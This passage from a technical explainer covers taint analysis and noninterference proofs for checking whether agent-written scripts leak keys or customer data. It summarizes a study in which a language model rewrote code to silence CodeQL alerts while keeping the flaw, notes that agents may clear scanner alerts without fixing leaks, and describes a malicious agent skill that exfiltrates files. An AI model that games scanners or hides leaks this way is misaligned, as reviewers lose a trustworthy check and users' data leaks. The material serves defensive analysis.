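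Field sensitivity means tracking the parts of an object separately. Without it, one secret in a dictionary taints every entry:

```python
job = {"auth": key, "name": "daily"}
print(job["name"])
```

A flow-sensitive analysis takes account of the order of statements. If `note` starts out clean and there is no loop, these two lines are harmless, but an analysis that ignores order will report them:

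```python
print(note)
note = key
```

Each kind of sensitivity removes false alarms but requires more time or memory. Field sensitivity can require especially large amounts when objects contain other objects, because the tool has to track a fact for every chain of fields, such as `request.headers.auth`. If every object has three fields that each hold another such object, one variable has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 chains of up to five fields.

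### FlowDroid

FlowDroid, a tool from 2014, combined these techniques for phone apps. In *FlowDroid*, Arzt, Rasthofer and colleagues describe an IFDS analysis that is sensitive to context, field and flow. It limits chains to five fields by default and creates facts only for tainted data, so report.py would need five entries rather than one for every possible combination.

Android apps have no single starting point. The operating system calls parts of them when the user opens a screen or presses a button. In one example, an app stores a password when it restarts and sends it by text message when the user presses a button, so the password leaks only if the restart comes first. FlowDroid reads the app's code and configuration files, then generates an artificial main function that can call the app's parts in any order the system allows. It builds the call graph and starts the analysis from that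 function. Agent-written web servers need similar treatment, because the web framework decides when to call their functions.

FlowDroid also handles objects that have more than one name, which matter in Python too:

```python
h = request["headers"]
h["Authorization"] = key
print(request)
```

The second line writes the key into `h`, but `request["headers"]` refers to the same dictionary. When FlowDroid finds tainted data being written to a field, it searches backwards through the code for other names for the object, then follows those names forwards. It treats the other names as tainted only after the write, so it would not report a `print(request)` placed before the second line.

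Arzt and colleagues tested FlowDroid on 39 small apps they had written for the test. It found 93% of the leaks, and 86% of its reports were correct. The tests left out implicit flows, which FlowDroid doesn't track. The apps may also be easier to analyze than real software, since they were small and written by the tool's own developers.

### How current tools state the rules

Semgrep, a tool that matches patterns in source code, takes its taint rules from YAML files. A rule for the key in the log could look like this:

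```yaml
rules:
  - id: key-in-log
    mode: taint
    languages: [python]
    severity: ERROR
    message: The dashboard key reaches a log
    pattern-sources:
      - pattern: os.environ["DASHBOARD_KEY"]
    pattern-sinks:
      - pattern: logging.error(...)
```

Some functions write a secret into an object passed as an argument, instead of returning the secret. For this case, Semgrep's *Advanced taint analysis techniques* describes the setting `by-side-effect: true`, which taints the argument.

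Pysa splits the same information between two kinds of file. In an example from Pyre, a configuration file names the kinds of source and sink and lists the combinations to report, while model files attach those names to particular functions. The models look like Python type annotations. For report.py they would be roughly:

```python
os.environ: TaintSource[Key, ReturnPath[_["DASHBOARD_KEY"]]]
def logging.error(msg, *args: TaintSink[Log]): ...
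```

`ReturnPath`, which Pyre recommends particularly for dictionaries, restricts the label to one entry, so other environment variables stay clean.

CodeQL turns the program into a database and runs queries on it. A taint query defines `isSource` and `isSink`, and can add `isBarrier` for sanitizers and `isAdditionalFlowStep` for flows that the standard rules miss. Models of library functions can be rows in a YAML file, as GitHub's *Customizing Library Models for Python* explains. This row would carry taint through the call on line 4 that reads the customer file:

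```yaml
- ["csv", "Member[DictReader]", "Argument[0]", "ReturnValue", "taint"]
```

Sanitizers used to require code in CodeQL's own query language. GitHub's *CodeQL now supports sanitizers and validators in models-as-data* (2026) announced that they can also be defined in YAML rows. Each row applies to a specified kind of query, so a team can accept an operation as safe for one purpose without accepting it for all.

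Library models matter a great deal for report.py, which defines no functions and makes nine calls to functions written by others. Tools differ in how they handle a missing model. FlowDroid analyzes the library's code if it can; for code in another language, it assumes by default that a tainted argument taints the result and the other arguments. According to Pyre, when Pysa can't see a function's code, it falls back on the "obscure" model, which passes taint from the arguments to the result. In CodeQL, by contrast, a call without a summary passes no taint on, as *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert* (Cao, Ding and Xu, 2026) explains. Without a model for `csv.DictReader`, a tool with that default would lose the customer label on line 4 and would not report the rows printed on line 12.

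A model can also be too narrow for confidentiality. GitHub's documentation says that a "taint" row is for outputs that an attacker can significantly control through the input. That definition suits injection attacks, but an attacker has little control over a count of late payers, so someone following it might leave out `sum` even though the count reveals information about the customers.

Writing taint flow models by hand is slow, and a language model can make mistakes when it writes them. Kishor, Nicolet and Dodds (2026), in *Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models*, let a language model propose them and then check the proposals with a separate algorithm. In their main example, a Go function takes a logger and a web request, and the proposed model has one flow, from the request to the logger. The checker lists every other flow that the function's inputs and outputs would allow, such as from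 the request to the returned error, and tries to prove that none of them occurs. The returned error is always a constant, so no data can flow into it. For flows that it can't exclude so easily, the checker works out what conditions the functions called inside would have to satisfy, then checks those conditions in turn.

Kishor and colleagues tested 97 proposed models from six Go codebases and proved them sound for 93% of the methods they covered. The proofs assume that the program has no data races, unsafe memory operations or reflection (code that inspects or changes the program as it runs), and they don't cover implicit flows. Any change to the program requires repeating the check.

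### What a report of no paths means

A report of no paths means that, in the code the tool analyzed and under the models it was given, the transfer rules carry no label from a listed source to a listed sink except through a listed sanitizer. The result does not cover sources or sinks that are missing from the lists.

An agent's data flows may depend on its written instructions as well as the analyzed code. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend what an agent can do. One skill for editing presentations told the agent to run a "backup" script after every edit, and the script uploaded the file to a stranger's server. The instruction looks routine without the script, which uploads whatever file it receives. Zhao and colleagues use a language model to translate the instructions into simple program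 statements, such as `read_file` followed by `http_post`, and join these to the scripts in one graph. They then trace labels through the graph. On 117 malicious and 117 harmless skills, the method found 95.2% of the malicious ones on average across five language models, and 80.2% of the skills it flagged were malicious. The translation is a weak point because any step the model leaves out is missing from the graph.

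The default list of sources can also be too short. CodeQL groups general-purpose sources into threat models, and by default it includes only data from the network. Environment variables and local files belong to a threat model that the user has to switch on. With the default settings, a query that relies on these groups would not treat line 3 or line 4 of report.py as a source, so it would report no paths even though the script leaks both the key and the customer records.

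An inspector can look for such gaps before trusting a clean result. Pyre's *Exploring Taint Models Interactively* describes a script for browsing the summaries Pysa writes after each run, which show whether it found taint in a given function. With any tool, the inspector can add `print(key)` to a copy of report.py and run the analysis again. If the tool doesn't report that line, its rules are probably missing the source or the sink. If it does, the rules cover the key and the `print`, but the inspector still has to check the customer file, the log and the library calls in between.

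## Where does taint analysis raise false alarms, and where does it miss leaks?

The first section used `if f(): print(key)` to show that no automatic analysis can be right about every program. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this to every question about what a program does, as opposed to how its text looks, unless the answer is the same for all programs. It follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no algorithm can determine for every function whether it finishes. If `f` can't read the key, prints nothing and returns true whenever it finishes, the program leaks the key exactly when `f` finishes, so an exact leak checker would also determine whether `f` finishes.

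A tool can still be right about report.py and most other scripts that agents write. To give an answer for every program, it solves an easier problem by checking whether a simplified model of the program contains a path from a source to a sink. The tool raises a false alarm when the model contains such a path but the program can never take it, and it misses a leak when the program takes a path that the model lacks.

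### Causes of error

| Cause | False alarms | Missed leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Aliases | Yes | Yes |
| Containers treated as one cell | Yes | Sometimes |
| Merged call contexts | Yes | No |
| Infeasible paths | Yes | No |
| Dynamic dispatch | Yes | Yes |
| Reflection and `eval` | Sometimes | Yes |
| Serialization | Yes | Yes |
| Files and databases | Sometimes | Yes |
| Subprocesses and other languages | Yes | Yes |
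| Unmodelled libraries | Yes | Yes |
| Wrongly trusted sanitizers | No | Yes |

A tool can miss a leak if it overlooks an alias, which is a second name for the same object. The opposite mistake happens here:

```python
def blank():
    return {"text": ""}

a, b = blank(), blank()
b["text"] = key
print(a["text"])
```

Taint analysis tools often identify an object by the line of code that creates it. If one line creates two dictionaries and the program stores a secret key in only one of them, such a tool treats them as the same object. It then reports a leak when the program outputs the dictionary that never held the key.

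Lists cause a similar problem:

```python
items = [key, "done"]
print(items[1])
```

Even a field-sensitive tool may keep one label for a whole list, because programs often work out an item's position only at run time. It would then report this `print`. If overwriting one item, as in `items[0] = "done"`, cleared the label of the whole list, the tool would miss a key at another position.

Even a context-sensitive tool can pair a value from one call with a destination from another:

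```python
def deliver(value, send):
    send(value)

deliver(key, post_to_dashboard)
deliver("done", print)
```

The key goes only to the dashboard, but if the call graph records only that `send` may be either function, the tool will report that the key reaches `print`.

Some paths in the control-flow graph are infeasible, meaning that no run can follow them:

```python
note = "done"
if debug:
    note = key
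if not debug:
    print(note)
```

The graph has a path through both branches, even though no run enters both. A tool can rule out some of these paths by tracking values as well as labels. *Taint Analysis via Heap-Aware Propagation* (2026) uses facts about the numbers in a program to discard taint on any path that those facts prove impossible.

With dynamic dispatch, the program chooses which function to call while it runs:

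```python
send = SENDERS[mode]
send(key)
```

If `mode` comes from a settings file, a cautious tool treats every function in `SENDERS` as one that might run, so it may report leaks through functions this company never uses. A tool that can't determine what `SENDERS` contains may follow none of those functions and miss a real leak.

Reflection lets a program look up its own parts by name, and `eval` runs text as code:

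```python
getattr(logging, level)("post failed: %s", request)
eval(command)
```

The first line may write the key to the log without the words `logging.error` appearing anywhere. The code that the second line executes doesn't exist until the script runs. A tool that assumed either line might do anything would have to report almost every program that contains such a line.

Serialization turns an object into text or bytes:

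```python
text = json.dumps({"auth": key, "name": "daily"})
print(json.loads(text)["name"])
```

The tool correctly gives `text` the label K. When the program turns the text back into a dictionary, the label doesn't show which entry was secret, so the tool labels both entries and reports the harmless `print`. If the tool has no rule for `json.loads`, it may drop the label and miss a line that prints the `auth` entry.

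Taint analyzers often lose track of data that leaves a program and comes back. If one script saves `last_request.json` and another prints it, an analyzer that checks each script separately won't connect the two. *Mystra* (2026) describes a run-time taint tracker with the same limit, since its labels are lost in outside storage unless someone writes a rule to reconnect them. Santra, Kirat and colleagues (2026) give an example in *ACaM* of three agent tools that are each harmless alone. The first caches a key in shared memory, the second writes that memory to a log, and the third uploads the log to a debugging service. When they planted such chains in real agents, approaches that used only static analysis scored at most 0.342 at reconstructing them. Their system, which joins all of an agent's tools in one graph and uses a language model to fill gaps, scored 0.980. An analyzer could avoid such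 misses by treating everything a program reads from a file as secret, but it would then flag many harmless programs.

The analysis also stops where another language begins:

```python
subprocess.run(["sh", "backup.sh", key])
```

A Python analyzer can tell that a program passes a sensitive key to a shell script, but not what the script does with the key. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* that their static checks had to be conservative at such boundaries between languages, so the checks blocked every shell command once a session contained a sensitive key.

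Unmodelled library calls require a similar choice. CodeQL drops the label by default, as the previous section explained. *Scalable Language Agnostic Taint Tracking using Explicit Data Dependencies* (Baker Effendi and Dreyer, 2025) describes a system for Joern, an open-source code analysis platform, that instead assumes data flows through any unmodelled call. Users can add a more exact model later without repeating the calculation. Until they do, Joern may raise a false alarm about a function that takes the key and returns a constant.

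A wrongly trusted sanitizer hides a leak completely:

```python
tag = hashlib.sha256(r["phone"].encode()).hexdigest()
print(tag)
```

Someone could recover a telephone number from its `sha256` hash, because there are few enough telephone numbers to hash them all and look for a match. A team might still list `sha256` as a sanitizer because its output looks like random characters, and taint analysis would then miss the leak.

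### The choice over implicit flows

Most taint tools ignore implicit flows, so they would pass this fragment, although it reveals whether a customer is late:

```python
if r["status"] == "late":
    flag = 1
else:
    flag = 0
print(flag)
```

Code that reads and converts data often contains such flows. *Neutaint* (2019) gives an example from TinyXML, a small XML parser, in which the input determines a result only through branches, so ordinary taint tools lose track of the input's influence. A proof can also miss these flows. In the Go example that Kishor and colleagues checked, no data flows into the returned error, but whether the function returns an error still reveals whether the request was empty.

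To catch such flows, a tool keeps a program-counter label, which records the confidentiality of the decisions that led to the current instruction. Inside the `if` above, that label is C because the condition reads a customer record. Any variable assigned there also gets the label C. This catches `flag`, but it would also catch a variable that gets the same value in both branches and so reveals nothing.

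Errors make the problem much worse. Line 5 of report.py fails if a `days_late` field isn't a number, so whether any later line runs depends on the customer records. If the agent added `print("done")` at the end, a strict tool would report a leak of customer data. The tool would be right if a field could contain "n/a", since a missing "done" would then reveal something about the file. If an earlier check ensures that every field is a number, the warning is a false alarm, but the tool has to prove this before it can drop the warning.

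The classic measurement of this cost is by King, Hicks and colleagues (2008), in *Implicit Flows*. They ran a checker that tracks both kinds of flow on six pieces of Java code, three for logging in to a server and three for encryption or hashing. They marked passwords and keys as secret and outputs as public, then checked by hand whether each reported path could occur. The last row of this table is what remains after subtracting the others from their totals:

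| Cause of alarm | Alarms | Real | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit flows | 17 | 17 | 0 |
| Implicit flows from ordinary branches | 46 | 32 | 14 |
| Implicit flows from unchecked exceptions | 757 | 51 | 706 |
| Other implicit flows | 67 | 62 | 5 |
| Total | 887 | 162 | 725 |

Unchecked exceptions are errors that Java doesn't require a programmer to handle, such as using an array position that doesn't exist. The checker often couldn't prove that these errors were impossible. It flagged nearly every line in one section of encryption code, although King and colleagues eventually confirmed by hand that none of those lines could fail.

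A tool that ignored implicit flows would have raised only 17 alarms, all of them real, but missed 145 of the 162 real leaks. King and colleagues recommend reading the explicit flows first, then the implicit flows from ordinary branches, and those from exceptions last. By the figures in the table, someone who stopped before the exceptions would read 63 alarms (7% of the total) and find 49 real leaks (30%).

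Not all of those 162 leaks were worth fixing. King and colleagues counted an alarm as real if the path could occur, even when it revealed something trivial such as the size of an encrypted message. They also chose login and encryption code because it was likely to contain implicit flows, so the balance of real leaks to false alarms could be different in a script like report.py.

Later studies found fewer extra leaks. *Sensitive Information Tracking in Commodity IoT* (2018) examined smart-home apps. In about two-thirds of them, a sensitive condition controlled whether the app sent something out, but tracking implicit flows added only six warnings, because most of those apps already leaked data explicitly. The study judged all six to be real leaks. They came from fixed messages such as "Gun case has moved!", which reveal the sensitive condition because the app sends them only when it is met.

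In 56 JavaScript programs, Staicu and colleagues found that the share of data labelled sensitive was 45.4% smaller on average when they tracked only explicit flows than when they also tracked branches that ran. In some groups of programs, tracking the branches as well required more than 2.5 times as many label operations. In five programs, the additional reports were all false alarms. But in ten browser programs that profiled visitors, for example by working out which fonts they had or which sites they had visited, the data reached the sink only through implicit flows. Browser protections often prevent such programs from reading the data directly.

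Many tool builders deliberately leave out implicit flows. *Liberalizing Dependency* (2010) notes that routine checks, such as access control and error handling, constantly create implicit flows, while explicit flows more often indicate a mistake in the program's logic. *Mystra* cites a 36.7-fold slowdown for one tool that tracks implicit flows at run time, with no demonstrated gain in detecting the flaws it looks for.

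That argument is stronger for injection flaws than for confidentiality. To inject a command, an attacker usually has to control the text that runs, and a branch that chooses between two fixed strings doesn't give that control. For confidentiality, the choice between the strings may itself reveal the secret. A reasonable compromise for report.py is to track implicit flows from a few important conditions, such as any test on the key, and to ignore implicit flows through errors. This would be unsafe if the agent might be trying to leak data, since it could do so through any condition the tool doesn't track.

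### CodeQL and natural rewrites

A change to the code can also make a tool miss a leak it previously reported. Cao and colleagues started with 172 flows that CodeQL had correctly reported in JavaScript packages with known vulnerabilities. Most of the flaws let an attacker reach the wrong files or run commands. For each alert, they gave a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, the source, sink and path, but not CodeQL's rules or library models. They told it to rewrite one function along the path so that CodeQL would no longer report the flow, while keeping the flaw and making the change look like routine maintenance. The model made three independent attempts at each flow.

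Of 514 valid rewrites, 70 silenced the alert. At least one attempt succeeded for 26.2% of the flows. Model use cost about $0.51 for each flow silenced. One author audited every rewrite, and a second rechecked all 70 successes. They traced the data by hand but didn't build working attacks.

CodeQL lost each of the 70 flows at a single point in the code. When Cao and colleagues restored the original code at that point and kept the rest of the rewrite, the alert returned. In 64 cases, CodeQL's model of a library function was incomplete. In 43 of these, the function was a URL parser, and the model carries taint to the query part of the address but not to the path. Another 17 involved joining pieces of text in forms that the model didn't cover. Three other rewrites used a function with no model, and the last three exposed gaps in the core analysis. Passing the data through extra variables alone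 never silenced the alert. A newer release of CodeQL also missed all 70 flows.

The same model also refactored the same functions without being shown the alert or told of any flaw. CodeQL still raised the alert after all 516 of these rewrites, even though they changed a median of 14 lines, compared with 3 for the successful rewrites. So ordinary tidying by a model seems unlikely to hide a flow that CodeQL can already detect. The evidence is a little weaker than 516 independent trials would provide, because the model usually made the same changes in all three attempts at a function.

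The refactoring test began with flows that CodeQL could detect, so it doesn't show how often an AI model's first draft contains one that CodeQL can't. If the model's usual way of writing a task contains such a flow, CodeQL may miss the same leak in hundreds of scripts. Programmers with different habits would probably write some versions that it could catch. But when one AI model writes all the scripts, correcting CodeQL's model of a single library could expose the leak in all of them.

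An agent can evade a scanner by accident. If its task is to clear the alert on line 11, it may keep editing until the scan is clean, even if the key still reaches the log. Similarly, GitHub counts an automatic fix as successful if the alert disappears, no new alert appears and the program's tests pass, but those tests usually check only that the program works.

Someone who wants to keep a leak needs no more information than an agent trying to fix it, since both can see the alert and rerun the scan. But the person keeping the leak can also keep trying and discard any version that a reviewer might notice. Cao and colleagues allowed the model three attempts with no feedback between them, so their 26.2% is a minimum for someone deliberately keeping a leak.

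An inspector can test for an accidental leak by setting `DASHBOARD_KEY` to a made-up value, forcing the post to fail and searching the log for that value. If the author may be hostile, the inspector also has to trace the key through the code by hand, because the script might behave differently under test. The study covered injection flaws, not leaked secrets, so the rate for a script like `report.py` could be higher or lower. But CodeQL relies on library models to track secrets too.

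### How many alerts are real?

The value of an alert depends on what share of programs leak. As an invented example, suppose an agent has written 1,000 programs and 5% of them leak. The tool detects 80% of the leaking programs and raises a false alarm on 10% of the clean ones.

Of the 50 leaking programs, the tool flags 40 and clears 10. Of the 950 clean programs, it flags 95 and clears 855. That makes 135 alerts, of which 40, or 30%, are real. Among the 865 cleared programs, 10 still leak, or 1.2%. In general, if p is the share of programs that leak, d the detection rate and a the false-alarm rate, then

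```
share of alerts that are real        = pd / (pd + (1 − p)a)
share of cleared programs that leak  = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − a))
```

The same tool gives very different results when p changes:

| Programs that leak | Alerts | Real alerts | Cleared programs | Leaks among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 107 | 8 (7%) | 893 | 2 (0.2%) |
| 5% | 135 | 40 (30%) | 865 | 10 (1.2%) |
| 20% | 240 | 160 (67%) | 760 | 40 (5.3%) |

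If few programs leak, most alerts are false and reviewers may stop reading them carefully. As leaks become more common, a larger share of alerts are correct, but a larger share of the cleared programs also leak.

Measured rates for generated code can be much worse than the invented ones. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared CodeQL and Semgrep with human judgments on 1,080 samples written by language models. People judged 61% of the samples secure, while CodeQL passed 80%, and only 61% of CodeQL's reports matched the human verdict. Per 1,000 samples, 390 were insecure and CodeQL flagged 200. If "reports" means alerts, CodeQL was right about 122 of the 200 and missed 268 insecure samples. If it means verdicts on all the samples, CodeQL was right about 100 of the 200 and missed 290. Either way, at least a third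 of the samples that CodeQL passed were insecure.

Semgrep passed 60%, close to the true figure of 61%, but only because its false alarms and misses nearly cancelled out. Only 65% of its reports were correct. Both tools were checking for many kinds of security weakness, so these rates don't apply directly to leaks of secrets. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) also notes that the two tools often disagree with experts about generated code, mainly because they don't account for the application's purpose.

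Automatic fixing can make a cleared program less trustworthy. In the 5% example, suppose an agent edits the 40 programs with real alerts, and in 26.2% of them, the rate in the CodeQL study, it silences the alert without removing the leak. The number of leaking programs that pass would then double, from about 10 to about 20. An agent that is trying to remove the leaks should do better, because the model in the study was instructed to preserve the flaw.

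### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is a more precise analysis, but Kishor and colleagues note that this can take hours and tens of gigabytes of memory for a large application. In their tests, the ordinary analysis timed out on 9 of 16 properties, and finished only when they supplied their checked library models.

A second analyzer catches only some of the rewrites that the first one misses. Cao and colleagues tried some of the successful rewrites on ODGen, a taint analyzer built independently of CodeQL, and njsscan, which matches patterns in the code. Of the 30 rewrites that were a fair test of both, 16 escaped all three tools. Repairing the library models would be more effective. The rewriting experiment cost about $23 in AI model use, so a tool's developers could repeat it whenever they change the library models. Some gaps in the library models may be deliberate, though, and closing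 them could bring back false alarms.

A tool can also mark code it can't resolve as unknown instead of safe, as the system built by Santra and colleagues does. Reviewers can then catch some leaks that would otherwise be missed, but they have to check the marked code themselves.

A team can reduce the number of unknowns by restricting its agents to a subset of the language. A checker could reject any program that uses `eval`, `exec` or a function name computed at run time, and send it back to the agent. This is less of a burden than it would be for human programmers, because an agent can rewrite the code in seconds. Report.py would pass such a check unchanged. A stricter subset might also exclude `**request` on line 9, which takes argument names from a dictionary, so the agent would have to write out `headers=` and `json=`.

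Some tasks, such as loading plug-ins that users choose, need the banned features. Ordinary libraries also use them internally. For example, Python's `dataclasses` module uses `exec`. The team would have to exempt such libraries and rely on models of them that can be incomplete. A ban on `eval` and reflection would have prevented few, if any, of the 70 silenced alerts in the CodeQL study, because nearly all involved ordinary library calls. The team would benefit more from also limiting agents to a short list of well-modelled libraries, though the agents could then do fewer jobs.

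Some decisions can wait until the program runs. Adam and colleagues give the example of a tool that writes a file to a path passed as an argument. Static analysis has to assume the path could be anything, so it rejects the tool even when the actual path is harmless. They wrapped each such operation in a small sandbox that checks the path when the tool runs, and used static analysis to confirm that no operation bypassed its sandbox. In three test scenarios, static checks alone blocked every harmful action but also one legitimate one, while the combination made no mistakes. Developers have to add the sandboxes to their code, and someone has to supply a policy for each call. The prototype handles only Rust, and Adam and colleagues expect more false rejections in Python, where sound analysis is much harder.

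## How can noninterference be proved for a given program?

The two main ways to prove noninterference are type systems and self-composition. A type system checks the program text line by line against a few rules about labels. Self-composition joins the program to a renamed copy of itself, and a verifier (a tool that proves statements about programs) then tries to show that both copies produce the same public output. Both methods cover implicit flows, which most taint tools ignore.

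### Properties of pairs of runs

A trace is the sequence of states a program passes through in one run. Many security rules apply to each trace separately. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of a rule that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. A monitor can catch any violation of this rule by watching a single run. Report.py breaks the rule whenever it runs normally, because it reads the customer file on line 4 and posts on line 9. It would break the rule even if it posted only the word "hello", so the rule is a poor substitute for confidentiality.

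Noninterference can't be a rule about single traces because, as the first section explained, one run doesn't show whether different secrets would have changed the output. Clarkson and Schneider call a condition on the whole set of traces a hyperproperty. If T is the set of all traces a program can produce, then

```
T satisfies a trace property P    if  T ⊆ P
T satisfies a hyperproperty H     if  T ∈ H
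```

P is a set of acceptable traces, while H is a set of acceptable programs, each represented by its own set of traces.

To refute termination-insensitive noninterference for a program without randomness, an inspector needs two finite traces that start with the same public data and produce different public output. Clarkson and Schneider call this kind of property 2-safety. Refuting some policies takes more traces. For example, if a system splits a key into three shares that are useless unless combined, and each run outputs one share, an inspector needs three traces to show that the key can leak.

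A proof about a design doesn't always carry over to the code. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit, with a policy that requires only that the possible outputs not depend on the secret. The design satisfies this policy. An implementation that always outputs the secret bit produces only outputs the design allows, but it leaks the secret. This can't happen with a 2-safety property, because removing some of a program's traces can't create a pair of traces that violates the property.

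### The typing rules

In *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis* (1996), Volpano, Smith and Irvine turned Denning's flow conditions into a type system. Their type checker rejects an attempt to put secret data in a public variable, much as an ordinary one might reject an attempt to add a number to a piece of text.

Their language has whole numbers, assignments, conditionals, loops and local variables. It has no `print`, so a program produces output by assigning to a variable that the observer can read. In the examples below, `out` is such a variable, so `out = x` stands for `print(x)`.

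Every variable has a fixed label. Write L(e) for the label of an expression e, pc for the program-counter label, ⊔ for the join and ≤ for "may flow to". The main rules are:

| Program text | Rule |
|---|---|
| A constant | Its label is public |
| `e + f` | Its label is L(e) ⊔ L(f) |
| `x = e` | Passes if L(e) ⊔ pc ≤ L(x) |
| `c` followed by `d` | Passes if both pass with the current pc |
| `if e: c else: d` | Passes if `c` and `d` both pass with pc ⊔ L(e) |
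| `while e: c` | Passes if `c` passes with pc ⊔ L(e) |

The program-counter label starts as public and returns to its earlier value after a conditional or loop. Volpano and colleagues get the same effect without a separate label by giving each command a type that guarantees a minimum label for every variable it assigns. This minimum must be at least as high as the label of any test that decides whether the command runs.

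Here is a version of the "busy month" leak, in which `overdue` is secret and `out` is public:

```
1  if overdue > 100:
2      busy = 1
3  else:
4      busy = 0
5  out = busy
```

If `busy` is public, typing fails on line 2, because pc is secret there and the assignment would put secret information in a public variable. If `busy` is secret, lines 2 and 4 pass but line 5 fails. The checker doesn't have to try each label in turn. It can treat L(busy) as an unknown and collect the conditions:

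```
secret ≤ L(busy)      from lines 2 and 4
L(busy) ≤ public      from line 5
```

No label satisfies both, so the checker rejects the program. Because the checker works out the intermediate labels this way, a person needs to label only the inputs and outputs.

### Why the rules are sound

The theorem says that a program which passes the rules satisfies noninterference. Let c be such a program, and let μ and ν be two memories that agree on every public variable. If c finishes from both, leaving memories μ′ and ν′, then

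```
μ′(x) = ν′(x)   for every public variable x
```

With more than two labels, the same holds for the variables at or below any chosen label.

The proof depends on two lemmas. The first says that an expression with a public label reads only public variables. The second says that a command which passes with a secret pc assigns only to secret variables. Volpano and colleagues then follow the two runs step by step and show that each step keeps the public variables equal:

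- For an assignment to a public variable, the expression reads only public variables. These are equal in the two runs, so the new values are equal too. An assignment to a secret variable leaves all the public ones alone.
- For a conditional with a public test, both runs take the same branch, and the argument continues inside it. With a secret test, the runs may take different branches, but neither branch can change a public variable.
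- For a loop, the same reasoning applies to each test. If the test is public, both runs go round the same number of times. If it is secret, the numbers may differ, but the loop can't change anything public.

Earlier proofs attached labels to values as the program ran and showed that the static check agreed with those labels, but they did not show that the labels were correct. Volpano and colleagues' theorem uses the language's ordinary semantics, which has no labels, so it describes what an observer can learn.

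The condition that both runs finish is important. This program passes the rules even if `late` is secret:

```
while late > 30:
    late = late
out = 1
```

If `late` is 31, the loop never ends and `out` never receives its value. An observer who waits long enough can guess that `late` is 31, but the theorem doesn't cover this case because it only compares runs that finish.

The theorem also fails if programs can use randomness. If a program could set `out` to a random number, two runs from the same memory might produce different output without any leak. Language models generate text partly at random, so a theorem about agents has to compare probabilities. Garby and colleagues proved such a theorem and checked the proof by machine in Lean, a language for writing proofs.

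### Harmless programs that fail

The typing rules reject the fragment from the first section that stores the key in `note`, replaces it with "done" and prints it. The first assignment requires `note` to be secret, while the output requires it to be public. Using a different variable for "done" solves the problem, and an agent could easily make that change. Renaming doesn't help here:

```
if late > 30:
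    out = 1
else:
    out = 1
```

The output is always 1, but the rules consider only where the program assigns to `out`, and both assignments depend on a secret test.

### Self-composition

To accept such programs, a tool has to reason about values. Clarkson and Schneider describe how Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk reduced a question about two runs of a program to a question about one run of a longer program. The longer program runs the original program P and then P′, a copy of P in which every variable has a new name. Noninterference requires that if the public inputs of P and P′ are equal at the start, their public outputs are equal at the end. Terauchi and Aiken extended the method to other properties that two finite traces can refute.

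Consider this four-line program, where `fee` is public, `late` is secret and both are whole numbers:

```
1  note = fee + late
2  note = note - late
3  if late > 30: note = fee
4  out = note
```

Typing rejects it, because line 2 computes `note` from a secret and line 4 sends the result to a public variable. The self-composed program is:

```
assume fee == fee2

note = fee + late
note = note - late
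if late > 30: note = fee
out = note

note2 = fee2 + late2
note2 = note2 - late2
if late2 > 30: note2 = fee2
out2 = note2

assert out == out2
```

The verifier has to prove the last line for all values of `late` and `late2`. After the second assignment, `note` equals `fee`, since adding and subtracting `late` cancels out. The `if` statement either leaves that value alone or stores it again, so `out` equals `fee`. By the same argument, `out2` equals `fee2`. The first line makes `fee` and `fee2` equal, so `out` equals `out2`, which completes the proof.

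If line 3 instead set `note` to 0, the proof would fail. The verifier could report a counterexample in which the fee is 5 in both copies, while `late` is 31 in one and 10 in the other. The outputs would then be 0 and 5, so the leak is real.

The verifier also has to use the same arithmetic as the real program. With a fee of 0.1, Python's rounding makes the output 0.09999999999999964 for a customer who is 10 days late, but 0.1 for one who is 31 days late. So the program that is safe for whole numbers leaks when the fee is a decimal.

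### Cost and precision

Self-composition is more precise but requires more work from both the tool and the person using it:

| | Typing | Self-composition |
|---|---|---|
| Work for the tool | Check each statement and solve the label conditions | Prove a statement about two copies of the program |
| Work for a person | Label the inputs and outputs | Label the inputs and outputs, and often describe what the loops do |
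| Secure programs | Rejects many | Has a proof in principle, but the tool may not find it |
| After a failure | Shows which line breaks a rule | May show two inputs that produce different outputs |

A program with ten separate `if` statements can have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths. The self-composed version can have 2²⁰, or about a million. Verifiers don't always examine paths one by one, but verification still tends to get harder as the program grows.

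Loops are usually harder to handle than branches because a verifier needs an invariant for each loop, a statement that remains true every time the loop repeats. Suppose a program adds up a list of public prices. If the first copy finishes before the second begins, the invariant has to describe exactly what the first loop computed so that the verifier can compare it with the second. Clarkson and Schneider also describe a parallel version, in which the two copies advance together. The invariant can then be that the two running totals are equal. This approach is harder to apply if a secret determines how many times the loop repeats, because one copy can finish before the other.

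In practice it would make sense to type the whole program first and use self-composition only for the parts that typing rejects.

### The repaired report.py

Suppose the agent changes line 11 to log only "post failed" and deletes line 12. Before either method can check the revised script, someone has to translate it into a language with precise rules, including rules for the library calls. Even simple features such as arrays need careful rules. In an example from Smith, a program writes a 1 at a secret position in an array of zeros and then searches for it. The value 1 is public, but its position reveals the secret, so the rule for arrays must also account for the position's label.

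Here is the part of report.py that counts the late payers, with `n` for the number of customers and `dash` for what the dashboard receives besides the key:

```
overdue = 0
i = 0
while i < n:
    if days[i] > 30: overdue = overdue + 1
    i = i + 1
dash = overdue
```

With the labels from the first section, `days` has the label {C} and `dash` has {K}. Whether `overdue` is incremented depends on a test on a customer record, so its label must include C. The last line then fails, because {C} may not flow to {K}.

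Self-composition rejects the script too. If one run reads a file whose only customer is 31 days late, and another reads a file whose only customer is 30 days late, the dashboard receives 1 from the first run and 0 from the second. A better verifier would still reject the script, because it violates strict noninterference.

The inspector can instead prove a weaker property by assuming, in the self-composed program, that both customer files give the same count. A proof would then show that the program reveals nothing about the records to the dashboard beyond that count. If the agent later added the first customer's telephone number to the request, the proof would fail. A proof can't determine whether the company should release the count at all, which is a question of declassification.

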